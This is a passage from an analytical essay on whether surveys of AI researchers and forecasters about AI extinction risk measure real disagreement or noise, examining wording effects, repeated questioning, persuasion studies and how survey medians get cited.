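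Some differences between groups are no larger than a modest wording effect. In the 2023 ESPAI, researchers who had graduated in Asia gave a median of 10% for extinction or something similar, compared with 5% for those who had graduated in Europe or North America. The medians were also 10% when the question asked about loss of control and 5% when it asked about AI advances in general. Both gaps are between round numbers, so they may exaggerate how much opinion differs. If a surveyor had asked European graduates about loss of control and Asian graduates about AI advances in general, the two groups might well have appeared to agree.

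## Is the spread between people real disagreement or noise?

A wide spread of answers to the same question could come from disagreement or from people answering at random. If a survey asks each person only once, we can't tell which from the width of the spread, however many people take part.

In one hypothetical group of 1,000 researchers, everyone has a fixed credence, with 200 people at each of 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%. In a second group of 1,000, nobody has a view, and each person picks one of those five numbers at random whenever a surveyor asks. Half of each group gets a new wording, which doubles the odds they would otherwise have stated. A month later, the surveyor asks everyone the same question again.

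| | Fixed credences | Numbers from a hat |
|---|---|---|
| Median, original wording | 5% | 5% |
| Median, new wording | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Share of the variation due to wording (in log-odds) | 2% | 2% |
| People who give the same answer a month later | 100% | 20% |
| Correlation between a person's two answers | 1 | 0 |

Both columns include a 2%, but it reflects real disagreement in only one of the groups. The surveyor can't tell which group that is without asking the same people again.

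Real respondents are presumably somewhere in between. A correlation of 0.5, for example, would leave the same ambiguity that divided Converse and his critics, because it would measure how much of the spread lasts but not how many people have a belief.

### What a spread is made of

Among people who read the same wording, the variation in answers has three parts:

observed variance = *L* + *W* + *O*.

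*L* is the lasting differences between people, such as one researcher being more worried than another whatever the wording. *W* is the differences in how people react to a particular wording. For example, the phrase "human inability to control" may alarm one person but not another. *O* is the variation from one occasion to the next, which could come from a mood, a headline or whichever imagined future comes to mind. The spread can be mostly real disagreement only if *L* is large.

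To measure the parts, a researcher has to ask the same people again, sometimes with the same wording and sometimes with different wording. Suppose that *L* makes up 60% of the variance, *W* 10% and *O* 30%. If people get the same wording a month later, *L* and *W* both reappear, and the correlation between the two sets of answers is 0.7. If they get a different wording, only *L* reappears, and the correlation is 0.6. The second correlation therefore gives *L*, the difference between the correlations gives *W*, and the remaining variance is *O*, provided that nobody has changed their mind in the meantime.

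Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein divide the variation in judgements in much the same way in their book *Noise* (2021). They call it level noise when some judges give longer sentences than others overall, pattern noise when some judges are harsh on one kind of case and lenient on another, and occasion noise when a judge would decide the same case differently on another day. These correspond roughly to *L*, *W* and *O*, with wordings in place of cases.

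They call all three "noise" because a defendant's sentence shouldn't depend on which judge hears the case. By that standard, lasting disagreement about extinction is noise too, at least for a government that wants one good estimate. But we want to know whether people hold different views, so level noise is what we are looking for.

### Two answers from the same researcher

Every researcher in the 2023 ESPAI was given both the question about an "extremely bad" outcome and one of the three about extinction. Grace and colleagues describe the answers as mostly consistent because the medians were all 5% or 10%. But the medians would also have been consistent if everyone had drawn their answers at random from the same set of numbers. Each researcher's pair of answers, available in the public data, is more useful because it shows whether those who gave high numbers to one question also gave high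 numbers to the other.

A high correlation between those answers would be weak evidence of lasting disagreement, because each person gave both in one sitting. Someone who has just typed 10% may remember it and want to look consistent, even if they made up the 10% on the spot. A mood or headline that affected the first answer is probably still affecting the second. In the example above, where lasting differences make up 60% of the variance, two wordings in one sitting could produce a correlation as high as 0.9, because variation between occasions would look like lasting differences.

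A low correlation would count more strongly against real disagreement but wouldn't rule it out, because one question assumes that machines will eventually do every task and the others don't. A researcher who doubts that such machines are possible could reasonably answer 30% to that question and 1% to the others.

One-time surveys can still show whether answers are related to other facts about the respondents, as random numbers would not be. In the ESPAI, answers vary with where people studied, so they are not pure noise. In the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute found that people who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear weapons and biological risks, so something about the forecasters must have affected their answers on more than one topic.

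The spread may reflect a real disagreement about something broader than AI. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, suggested in an interview that forecasters may differ in how fragile or resilient they think the world is (Rodriguez and Harris, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, 2024).

People may also differ in how they use numbers. Karger recalls a podcast on which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said that she had to be an optimist about extinction from AI and put the chance at about 15%. A sceptical forecaster in one of the institute's later projects said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." The optimist's figure is fifteen times the figure the sceptic calls high. If both of them always use numbers in this way, the gap between their answers would remain however often they were asked, and it would count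 towards *L* even though it isn't a disagreement about AI.

### Four months of argument

The XPT comes closer to asking people twice, because its forecasters gave a first estimate in private and a final one after months of discussion. The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, and the AI experts' from 6% to 3%. Karger describes persuasion as "largely a wash".

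How much the two groups converged depends on the scale. The gap between the medians shrank by more than half in percentage points, from 5.5 to 2.6, but only from 2.5 to 2.1 in log-odds. Karger puts little weight on even this movement, partly because the forecasts weren't independent of each other and partly because news about AI safety may have reassured the experts. Dropouts may also have contributed. According to a comment under the institute's announcement, 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the first and last medians may come from rather different sets of people.

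The institute says that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, even though it was paying people to be persuasive. Steady medians alone could hide a lot of individual movement, as they did in Converse's panel. If forecasters had been inventing a number each time, the organisers should have seen many large changes in both directions.

The pattern of agreement also counts against pure invention. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander points out that experts and superforecasters gave similar answers where there was a clear record to extrapolate from, such as global warming or how often the World Health Organization declares an emergency. They disagreed more about things that had never happened. That wider spread proves little, because noise should also be worst where evidence is thinnest. But noise alone gives no reason to expect the experts'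 estimates to be higher than the superforecasters', as they were in most categories of risk.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

Perhaps the XPT's forecasters didn't change their forecasts because they had 59 questions to deal with and never examined this one thoroughly. The institute tested that idea in April and May 2023 by bringing together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI to work out why they disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes this adversarial collaboration.

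The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers familiar with AI, whom the organisers expected to answer above 10%. For eight weeks, both groups read, forecast, argued online and held video calls in pairs. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

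The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity doesn't recover for at least a million years. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%.

Rosenberg and colleagues also list everyone's first and last forecasts. Excluding one sceptic who mistyped the first number, the correlation between the two forecasts is 0.97 in log-odds for the other 21 people. That figure is inflated because the organisers chose groups whose forecasts were far apart, so only a very large change would move someone from one group's range to the other's. The correlation is 0.94 within the concerned group and about 0.86 among the sceptics, after also excluding one who went from one in 100 million to one in a million. The typical participant's forecast moved by 0.34 in log-odds, less than half the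 distance between 5% and 10%, while the groups' medians started 5.8 apart.

However, these people were all revising a number they had already given, and they could leave it unchanged with no effort. The correlations would probably have been lower if they had answered again on a blank form a month later.

The explanations people gave for their revisions are as informative as the numbers, because they include the sort of reasons that should change a forecast. One concerned participant cut a forecast from 60% to 30%, partly because the public and leading figures had started to take the danger seriously, which made a slowdown more likely. One sceptic revised a forecast after realising that they had misjudged the definition of a collapse, which would involve the death of at least 85% of people.

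Other revisions look more like noise. The sceptic who settled on one in a million had gone back and forth over how many zeros to use, and made the last change "with frankly very little in the way of logic". Another tried a series of questions, taken from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, that build up the risk step by step, and got about a hundredth of the 0.2% they had been giving when asked directly. They put the difference down partly to a dislike of forecasting 0%, and then lowered their direct answer only to 0.1%. So a different way of asking could change a committed forecaster's answer by a factor of a hundred, even though the direct answer barely changed in two months.

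That makes the tiny probabilities hard to take literally. A sceptic's choice between one in a thousand and one in a million may be a matter of taste. The difference between the sceptics and the people who said 25% is much harder to dismiss as noise, because the two groups could explain what they disagreed about.

Both groups expected AI to outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. They disagreed about how long AI would take to go far beyond human abilities, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would remain to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

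When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of disasters, including a halving of the population, most of the disagreement disappeared. The medians were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. People inventing numbers would be unlikely to agree about powerful AI, differ by a factor of 250 about catastrophe this century, and then nearly agree again about the next millennium.

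Rosenberg and colleagues also checked whether people's forecasts fitted together. Participants gave the probability of a catastrophe, the probability of some earlier event, and the probability of a catastrophe if that event happened. If the event has a 10% chance and would make a catastrophe 50% likely, then the overall chance of a catastrophe must be at least 5%. Three numbers picked evenly between 0% and 100% would break the rules of probability about half the time. The organisers discarded only 13 of 647 sets, or 2%. (They had first let people correct their mistakes, so the original error rate was higher.)

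### An hour at Harvard

An audience at Harvard changed its views much more easily. In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk there of about 13 minutes based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then raised counterarguments in a conversation with him of about 35 minutes, and afterward the audience asked questions. Soares and Kestin surveyed the audience before and after the event and report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

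The question was close to the ESPAI's, but respondents had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and they chose from seven ranges instead of filling in a blank box. Among the 89 people whose two surveys could be matched, the median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Using the midpoints, this is an increase from 50% to 70%, or 0.85 in log-odds, which is slightly larger than the log-odds increase from 5% to 10%.

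The median exaggerates how much the audience moved. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 went up and 6 went down, and the mean rose by only about six points. If the changes were all noise, about as many people would have gone down as up. If the event itself lowered nobody's estimate, the six falls were noise, and we should expect about six of the rises to be noise too, which leaves about 23 people whom the event moved. This estimate is rough and may understate the noise, because people could easily remember the range they had chosen an hour earlier.

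The audience could have had real beliefs and still changed their answers. If they heard a good argument for the first time, they should have learned from it and updated. They may also have gone along with a persuasive speaker, or felt that a higher number was the polite response, a possibility that Soares and Kestin raise themselves. Or their opinions may have been so unstable that a different talk would have moved them just as far the other way.

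The people who knew least about the subject moved most:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level (by their own account) | 10 | 0% | 20% |

Learning would produce this pattern, because the newcomers hadn't heard the arguments before. Unstable opinions would produce it too, because people who have barely considered a subject are easily swayed. People whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident, which Soares and Kestin take as a sign that they were updating their beliefs. The rise in confidence is some evidence of updating, but a vivid talk can make people feel sure without teaching them much.

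A later survey would help to separate these explanations, because politeness should wear off within weeks while learning should mostly last. Short conversations can have lasting effects. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes earlier work in which a personalised, evidence-based conversation with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. To test for lability, the organisers could send a random half of the audience to an equally good talk by a sceptic. If each half adopted its speaker's view, the original answers can't have had much basis.

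The Harvard result is compatible with the XPT result. The Harvard audience mostly heard one side's case, along with some objections, from someone who had written a book about it. XPT forecasters heard from capable people on both sides, whose arguments may have cancelled out.

### Loyalty to a number

Stable forecasts are imperfect evidence of real disagreement, because someone who has told colleagues "25%" and written a page defending it has reasons unrelated to AI to say 25% again. The organisers of the adversarial collaboration picked concerned participants partly for their ability to present that side's views, and someone chosen to represent a side may feel awkward about changing their mind. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one XPT participant wondered whether strong team identities had encouraged "tribal stubbornness" on both sides.

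Some of the XPT's results fit this suspicion. Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future, but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried others were about the long run. Karger and colleagues think that forecasters looked more freely for evidence on their own side as the risk of an embarrassing result fell. Forecasters can side with their group about 2100 at little risk, since nobody will check those forecasts soon.

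In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics would learn most about AI risk if superforecasters changed their minds about it. For the concerned group, alignment researchers changing their minds was the second most informative of several dozen possible events. Rosenberg and colleagues think people are more likely to be treating a trusted person's change of mind as a sign of new evidence than conforming, but they say they have not yet separated the two explanations.

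Loyalty can't fully explain the spread, though. The XPT's first forecasts were private, and the experts' median was already twelve times the superforecasters' before anyone had a position to defend in front of a team, although some experts had probably defended one elsewhere. In the adversarial collaboration, six of the eleven concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, which isn't what we would expect if they were answering out of loyalty to the worried side.

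Alexander is unusually candid about his public estimate. He had previously put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%. After reading the XPT's results, he lowered it to 20–25%, which he described as the lowest he could get from the "mysterious-number-generating lobe" of his brain. This was a smaller change than he thought the experts' record might demand, and he couldn't fully explain why he didn't go lower. He evidently believes something, but if a survey recorded 33% one year and 22% the next, it would still be hard to tell from those answers whether he was reporting a belief or a habit.

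Scientists who have data to argue about are also often reluctant to change their minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars whether working with an opponent had changed either side's beliefs. About 34% reported some updating, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify. The lack of updating does not suggest that the 24% had no opinion about their own research.

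A better test would ask people again after several months, in private and without showing them their earlier answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* announces longitudinal work, which follows the same people over time. This work could supply the repeated answers that the ESPAI lacks, particularly if the organisers varied the wording between rounds. They would still need to ask at short intervals as well as long ones, because AI changes quickly and an honest forecaster's answer should change with it.

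Another approach is to check whether forecasters change their probabilities in response to events as they said they would. Results so far have favoured neither experts nor superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. They had mostly made similar short-term forecasts, so those questions could hardly have separated them.

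The adversarial collaboration found one nearer-term event on which the two groups differ. The question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. The concerned group's median was 25% and the sceptics' was 1%. If this happened, the median sceptic would raise their probability of an existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.25%, and the median concerned participant would raise theirs from 22.9% to 30.5%. Two of the sceptics said they would go to 5%, a commitment that someone merely reciting a number would have no reason to keep.

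## Do people who have thought about AI risk give steadier answers?

The people in the adversarial collaboration had spent dozens of hours on AI risk, and their forecasts barely moved. Most researchers who answer AI surveys have spent far less. Converse thought a minority of his panel held stable opinions and the rest had none. If the AI researchers are similar, those who had already thought about AI risk should be less affected by a change of wording. Surveys of AI researchers haven't reported whether they are, though they have reported whether people who have thought more give higher numbers.

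### Five per cent without thinking about it

The 2023 ESPAI asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, with an example for each of the five possible answers. "Very little" meant something like "I can't remember thinking about this", and "a little" meant that it had come up in conversation a few times. The example for the fourth level, "a lot", was "I have thought enough to have my own views on the topic". Roughly 40% chose one of the top two levels, including 10.3% who chose the fifth, "a great deal". So most respondents placed themselves below the level that mentions having their own views, though some of them may have had views anyway.

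Grace and colleagues compared the top two levels with the bottom two:

| | "Very little" or "a little" thought | "A lot" or "a great deal" |
|---|---|---|
| Median for extinction or similar | 5% | 9% |
| Median for an "extremely bad" outcome | 5% | 5% |
| Share giving that outcome more than 10%, as published | 34% | 71% |

The 71% can't be right, because a group's median can't be 5% if 71% of the group answered more than 10%. The same column puts only 41% of these people above 10% for an "extremely good" outcome, which conflicts with their median of 15% for that outcome. Swapping the 71% and the 41% removes both conflicts, so the two figures were probably switched by mistake. The last row would then read 34% and 41%, which also fits the 38% of all respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least 10%. People who had thought more were therefore probably a little more worried, rather than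 "substantially" more worried as the paper states.

Katja Grace uses the 5% in the first column to answer the objection that worried researchers may have skewed the median by being keener to respond. She argues in the AI Impacts FAQ that if someone has barely thought about a topic, concern about it is unlikely to be their reason for taking a 15-minute survey. The respondents in that column gave the same median as everyone else, so the median doesn't depend on worried researchers being overrepresented.

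That seems right, but the same fact can also support the view that people had no belief to report. Some of these people couldn't remember ever thinking about smarter-than-human machines, and as a group they gave the same figure as the whole survey. Perhaps people just write 5% when they mean "unlikely but not negligible".

Both uses can be correct, because Grace's argument is about who answered and the other is about what they meant. Her argument would work even if everyone in the first column had typed the first number that sounded reasonable. But then her defense of the median against the objection about who answered would rely on the people whose answers are most open to the objection about what they meant.

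A stock answer explains the middle of the distribution better than the rest. About a third of the people who had thought little about the subject put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%, so they weren't all defaulting to the same number. Perhaps they used different stock phrases, or had different hunches about technology.

### A test that the existing data might allow

Comparing how much the wording changes each group's answers might separate these possibilities, though comparing medians can't. If people who have thought about AI risk have a view to report and others are improvising, the wording should affect the first group's answers less. The appendix by Grace and colleagues breaks down the answers by level of thought, but not the wording effects. Anyone can check those if ESPAI's public data link each person's level of thought to the version they saw.

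The extinction questions are poorly suited to testing this because the wording effect is too small. The words about loss of control raised the share answering 10% or more by about four percentage points. If they had no effect on people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal", the effect among everyone else would be about seven points. With groups of this size, chance alone would produce a gap that wide between the two effects about one time in six.

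The questions about full automation are more promising, because describing it by tasks or by occupations changed the answers far more. If prior thought halved that difference, we should be able to see that in the data. The survey also has a better measure of thought for these questions, since it asked how much people had thought about when HLMI would arrive, though only 7.6% said "a great deal".

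If wording had a smaller effect on people who had thought more about AI risk, that wouldn't show that the thinking made their answers steadier. Grace and colleagues point out that people may think a lot about AI's impacts because they are already concerned. Likewise, people who already have firm opinions might seek out the topic.

### Knowing the vocabulary

People may exaggerate when asked how much they have thought about AI risk. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) instead asked respondents to rate their familiarity with four concepts from AI safety and four from machine learning, from "never heard of it" to "know it well". They also said how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. Most of the people invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. About 10% responded, and these 111 respondents were mostly academics.

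Many respondents didn't know the safety concepts. For example, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as keeping themselves running. People who knew the concept better were less inclined to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated (correlation −0.23) or that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly (−0.30).

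Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the literature, but the correlations only weakly support this. A correlation of −0.23 means that familiarity is associated with only about 5% of the variation in agreement. The correlation also depends on the statement. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had almost no relation (0.09) to agreeing that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The sample also included about ten AI safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship that Field took part in. On a five-point scale of agreement that the risks are overstated, they averaged 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics. Even a group that small could produce much of the correlation by itself when its answers are so different.

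General knowledge of AI doesn't seem to be linked to concern in the same way. Field found that the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with the machine learning concepts. In the 2023 ESPAI, 58% of all respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 48% of those with 20 or more years in their field.

None of this measures steadiness, since Field asked respondents how much they agreed with statements, not for probabilities, and everyone saw the same statements. In the closest thing to a test, Field randomly assigned respondents one of four short passages, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article, then asked for their opinions again. Their opinions hardly changed, as we would expect from people with settled views. But only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per passage, so the survey could easily have missed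 a moderate effect.

### Would experts give tiny numbers too?

The public's estimate fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million under a different wording, the largest wording effect on record, and people then argued about whether experts' estimates would also drop. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, speaking personally, expected the format to affect the tournament's participants less, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities than the public.

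A critic agreed but thought that even a smaller effect could be a serious problem. If the 1-in-X format lowered the AI experts' answers by a factor of 10,000 and the superforecasters' by a factor of 1,000, both groups would be affected far less than the public. Yet the experts' 3% would become about 1 in 330,000 and the superforecasters' 0.38% about 1 in 260,000, so the well-known gap between them would almost disappear. Even a factor of 100 would turn the ESPAI's 5% into 1 in 2,000.

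Grace's reply draws on the question about prior thought. If seeing examples of rare events made people settle on tiny probabilities, those who think about AI risk for years should get there by themselves, because they would run into such examples sooner or later. In fact, respondents who had thought a lot gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. (This survives the correction to the 71%.)

Her reply is good evidence that thinking about AI doesn't by itself lead people to estimate the risk at one in a million, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of the format. Someone who concluded that the risk was one in a million would have little reason to keep thinking about it, so they might well be among the people who had thought less. People who follow the debate also mostly see the risk given as a percentage, and the survey asked all of them for percentages. They may never have tried to place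 AI on a scale that includes lightning.

Grace and colleagues suggest that knowledge of AI and quantitative training may make their respondents less sensitive to wording. That may be true, but researchers with the same training still put the automation of all occupations decades after the automation of all tasks.

Asking experts in both formats could settle this, but nobody seems to have published such a test on AI researchers or superforecasters.

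### Strong opinions and loaded questions

Survey researchers long assumed that wording mainly sways people with weak opinions. Krosnick and Schuman (1988), in *Attitude Intensity, Importance, and Certainty and Susceptibility to Response Effects*, tested this with 27 experiments in American telephone surveys between 1974 and 1984. In each, half the sample heard one version of a question and half heard another. Interviewers then asked how strongly people felt, how certain they were, or how much the issue mattered to their vote.

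Here are some of the wording effects they found, in percentage points:

| What changed | Among people with stronger opinions | Among people with weaker opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the answers, on whether oil will run out (1982) | 8.9 | 18.3 |
| An earlier question, on abortion (1979) | 10.1 | 28.1 |
| The same change, on abortion (1983) | 25.0 | 22.0 |
| "Forbid" or "allow" speeches against democracy (1983) | 17.0 | 18.9 |
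| The same change, on a five-point scale (1984) | 21.7 | −0.1 |
| Offering a middle option, on marijuana penalties (1976) | 9.5 | 23.2 |

Across 31 comparisons, the effect was larger among people with weaker opinions in 15 and among people with stronger opinions in 16. Three attempts failed to repeat the 1979 abortion result, which had looked like clear support for the old assumption. Only the middle option gave the expected result, with people with weak opinions more likely to choose it in all three experiments. For three other kinds of change combined, including "forbid" versus "allow", the effect was slightly larger among people with stronger opinions.

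The oil question also shows that comparing wording effects between groups depends on the scale. Among people who felt certain, the share expecting oil to run out rose from 7.8% to 16.7% when that answer came last. Among the uncertain, it rose from 28.7% to 47.0%. The second change is about twice as large in percentage points, but in log-odds the changes are similar, at 0.86 and 0.79. Anyone who compares wording effects between researchers with high and low estimates of extinction will also have to choose between these scales.

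One possible reason a firm opinion doesn't help is that many wording effects come from what the words mean. "Forbid" sounds harsher than "not allow", even to people with firm opinions. Likewise, a researcher with a firm view in words still has to put a number on it. The middle option is different because it gives people with weak opinions an answer that fits, much as a box for "haven't thought about this" would.

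Later research gives the old assumption more support. In the review *Survey Research*, Krosnick (1999) explains many of these effects by "satisficing", which means settling for a good enough answer instead of working out the best one. People do this more when a question is hard, when they don't care, and when they have had little practice thinking about the topic. Several studies found that answer order has more influence on people with weaker cognitive skills. Krosnick calls the 1988 result "the only surprise" in the evidence on order effects.

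By that account, AI researchers should resist wording effects that come from answering with little effort, and those practiced in thinking about AI risk should resist them best. But a question about human extinction is hard for anyone, and this one came at the end of the survey.

Feeling strongly about an issue is also different from having thought about it. Krosnick and Schuman mention a 1985 study that comes closer to measuring prior thought. The order of the answer choices mattered slightly more on issues people had never heard or read about than on issues where they had already made up their minds. But people can think about an issue and remain undecided. In the research that Zaller and Feldman cite, earlier questions swayed people who cared about an issue and had mixed feelings about it. A researcher who has read both sides of the AI debate and remains torn might be easier to sway than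 one who quickly dismissed the risk years ago.

A survey of AI researchers would therefore need to ask whether people feel torn as well as how much they have thought about AI risk. It would also do better to ask this before the question whose wording it varies. Krosnick and Schuman measured the strength of an opinion just after that question, usually with a single item. Lavine, Huff and colleagues (1998), in *The Moderating Influence of Attitude Strength on the Susceptibility to Context Effects*, took several measures three weeks before one of their experiments. Bassili and Krosnick (2000), in *Do Strength-Related Attitude Properties Determine Susceptibility to Response Effects?*, also measured how long people took to answer, which is harder to fake than a claim to have thought a great deal.

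If the answers of researchers who had thought more about AI risk differed less between percentages and the 1-in-X format, that would be good evidence that they had views which others lacked. Equal shifts in both groups would not show that nobody had a view, because changing a single word in a question about free speech shifted answers by 17 points even among Americans who were certain of their views.

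## What can a survey median be cited for?

People quote survey medians whether or not the underlying answers are stable. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic about extinction risk in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. His post drew over 110 million views. Lawmakers who want a better source than one insider's estimate may well turn to a survey median.

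A survey median can help show that many researchers take the risk seriously, or that one group is more worried than another, even if the wording raises or lowers everyone's numbers. It is much weaker support for the claim that the risk is about 5%.

### "Nobody in the field is worried"

Katja Grace's main defence of her survey, in the AI Impacts FAQ, is that even uncertain guesses are informative if they show that some people who work in AI worry about extinction. People have often assumed that nobody in the field does, which, if true, would be a good reason for the public to relax.

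The median is hardly needed to show that some AI researchers give an "extremely bad" outcome a substantial probability. In 2023, 38% of the 2,704 people who answered the question about that outcome gave it at least a 10% chance. That is about 1,030 of the roughly 20,000 people AI Impacts had invited. Even if everyone who ignored the invitation would have answered 0%, about one in twenty researchers at leading venues put the chance at 10% or more.

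The claim that *half* of AI researchers give at least a 5% chance needs more, because the 85% who didn't respond would have to resemble the 15% who did. Both claims also need a 10% answer to mean that the person takes the risk seriously. Someone who would have written "1 in 10 million" on another form arguably does dismiss it. (Some researchers dismiss it openly. In 2022 a quarter of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a 0% chance.)

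Grace also combines answers to different versions of the extinction question. At least half of the people who got the hundred-year version answered 5% or more, and so did at least half of those who got the loss-of-control version. Any catastrophe covered by either version also counts toward the risk of an AI catastrophe at any time, so she argues that the respondents as a whole put that risk at 5% or more.

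Having different people answer each version doesn't by itself invalidate the argument. They were assigned at random, so the hundred-year group's answers are a fair guide to what everyone would have said about the next hundred years. If each person would give at least as high a number for the undated question, the undated median can be lower only by chance.

This inference assumes a consistency that the survey gives reason to doubt. The same reasoning, applied to the 10% median for loss of control, implies a median of at least 10% for all AI advances together, but the people who answered that question directly gave a median of 5%. Grace's conclusion still holds without the inference, because the 1,321 people who got the undated question also gave a median of 5%.

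A different survey can be cited for the opposite claim, that researchers aren't worried. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed responses from 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. They object to asking for a probability of extinction because they think it treats researchers as having privileged access to the future and hides how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are. They asked instead, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% of the answers were about existential risk.

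*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, by team member Karanam, says the survey "suggests not". That doesn't follow, because no worry got more than 11%, and the same reasoning would imply that researchers aren't concerned about anything. Only 4% named privacy, yet when the same researchers could tick as many harms as they liked from a list, the use of data without consent came in the top three. Someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry most about fraud or propaganda, which are already happening.

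### Rising, falling, higher, lower

A change in the median over time is in principle safer to cite than any single median, because wording that inflates everyone's answer should inflate it in every round. AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical for this reason, and the median for an "extremely bad" outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

The share of respondents who gave that outcome a probability of at least 10% fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, a drop too large to put down to chance. The median didn't reflect this fall because fewer than half gave 10% or more in either year.

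The fall from 48% to 38% also doesn't show that researchers became less worried. In 2022 AI Impacts invited people who had published at two venues, and in 2023 it invited people from six. Measuring a trend requires the same population as well as the same wording, so a fair comparison would use only the 2023 respondents from the original two venues.

Comparing surveys also requires that they ask the same question. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That may reflect growing fear of extinction, but people can also want a slowdown because of jobs or cyberattacks, and a 5% probability can't be compared directly with the share of researchers who favour a slowdown.

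Comparisons between groups go wrong in much the same way. Here are four results that a journalist might put side by side:

| Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Assumption | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, from AI | None | None | 5% |
| 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no cause named | 2100 | None | 25% |
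| Audience at a Harvard talk, beforehand, March 2026 | As for the 2023 researchers | None | AI companies proceed largely unimpeded | 40–60% |
| Panel of AI experts, May–June 2026 | More than 10% of people die within five years, from AI | 2100 | Slow or rapid AI progress by 2030 | 2% or 10% |

The gap between the first two rows is 1.85 in log-odds, more than twice the step from 5% to 10%, so the safety leaders probably are more worried than the average researcher. This is unsurprising, because they were attending an invitation-only summit on existential risk, and people who think the risk is negligible rarely choose careers working on it. Their 25% is good evidence of what people at such a summit think, but not of what AI experts in general think.

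The median also covers outcomes other than extinction. One of the 59 put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. For the Harvard audience, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists several reasons for the gap besides a real difference of opinion, including the changes to the question and more than two years of AI progress.

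The last row comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which avoids most of these problems by asking AI experts, superforecasters and the public the same questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the experts' median probability that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 was 62%. The superforecasters' median was 70% and the public's was 35%. In the institute's 2022 tournament, however, superforecasters were much less worried than AI experts about extinction. So even a well-made comparison supports only a claim about the specific outcome in the question, not a claim that one group is "more worried about AI" in general.

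### Is the risk about 5%?

This claim requires the researchers to be roughly right as well as sincere, and Grace doesn't say that they are roughly right. She calls the forecasts rough estimates and points out that predictions this varied must be fairly inaccurate on average, though the group's combined judgement might still be good.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in "AI as Normal Technology" that a subjective estimate needs a basis in past cases or theory as much as any other estimate does. The only difference is that the forecaster doesn't have to explain that basis. Combining many such estimates doesn't help if the forecasters share a bias. AI researchers may well share one, since people often enter the field because they believe AI can change the world.

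The choice of average matters too. The survey's median is 5% and its mean is 16.2%, and averaging in log-odds can give another figure. In Adamczewski's example, the ordinary average of 1% and 10% is 5.5%, and lowering the first forecast to 0.1% barely changes it. Averaging in log-odds gives 3.2% for the first pair and 1.0% for the second. Someone who cites 5% as the expert estimate has chosen the median over these other methods, usually without a reason.

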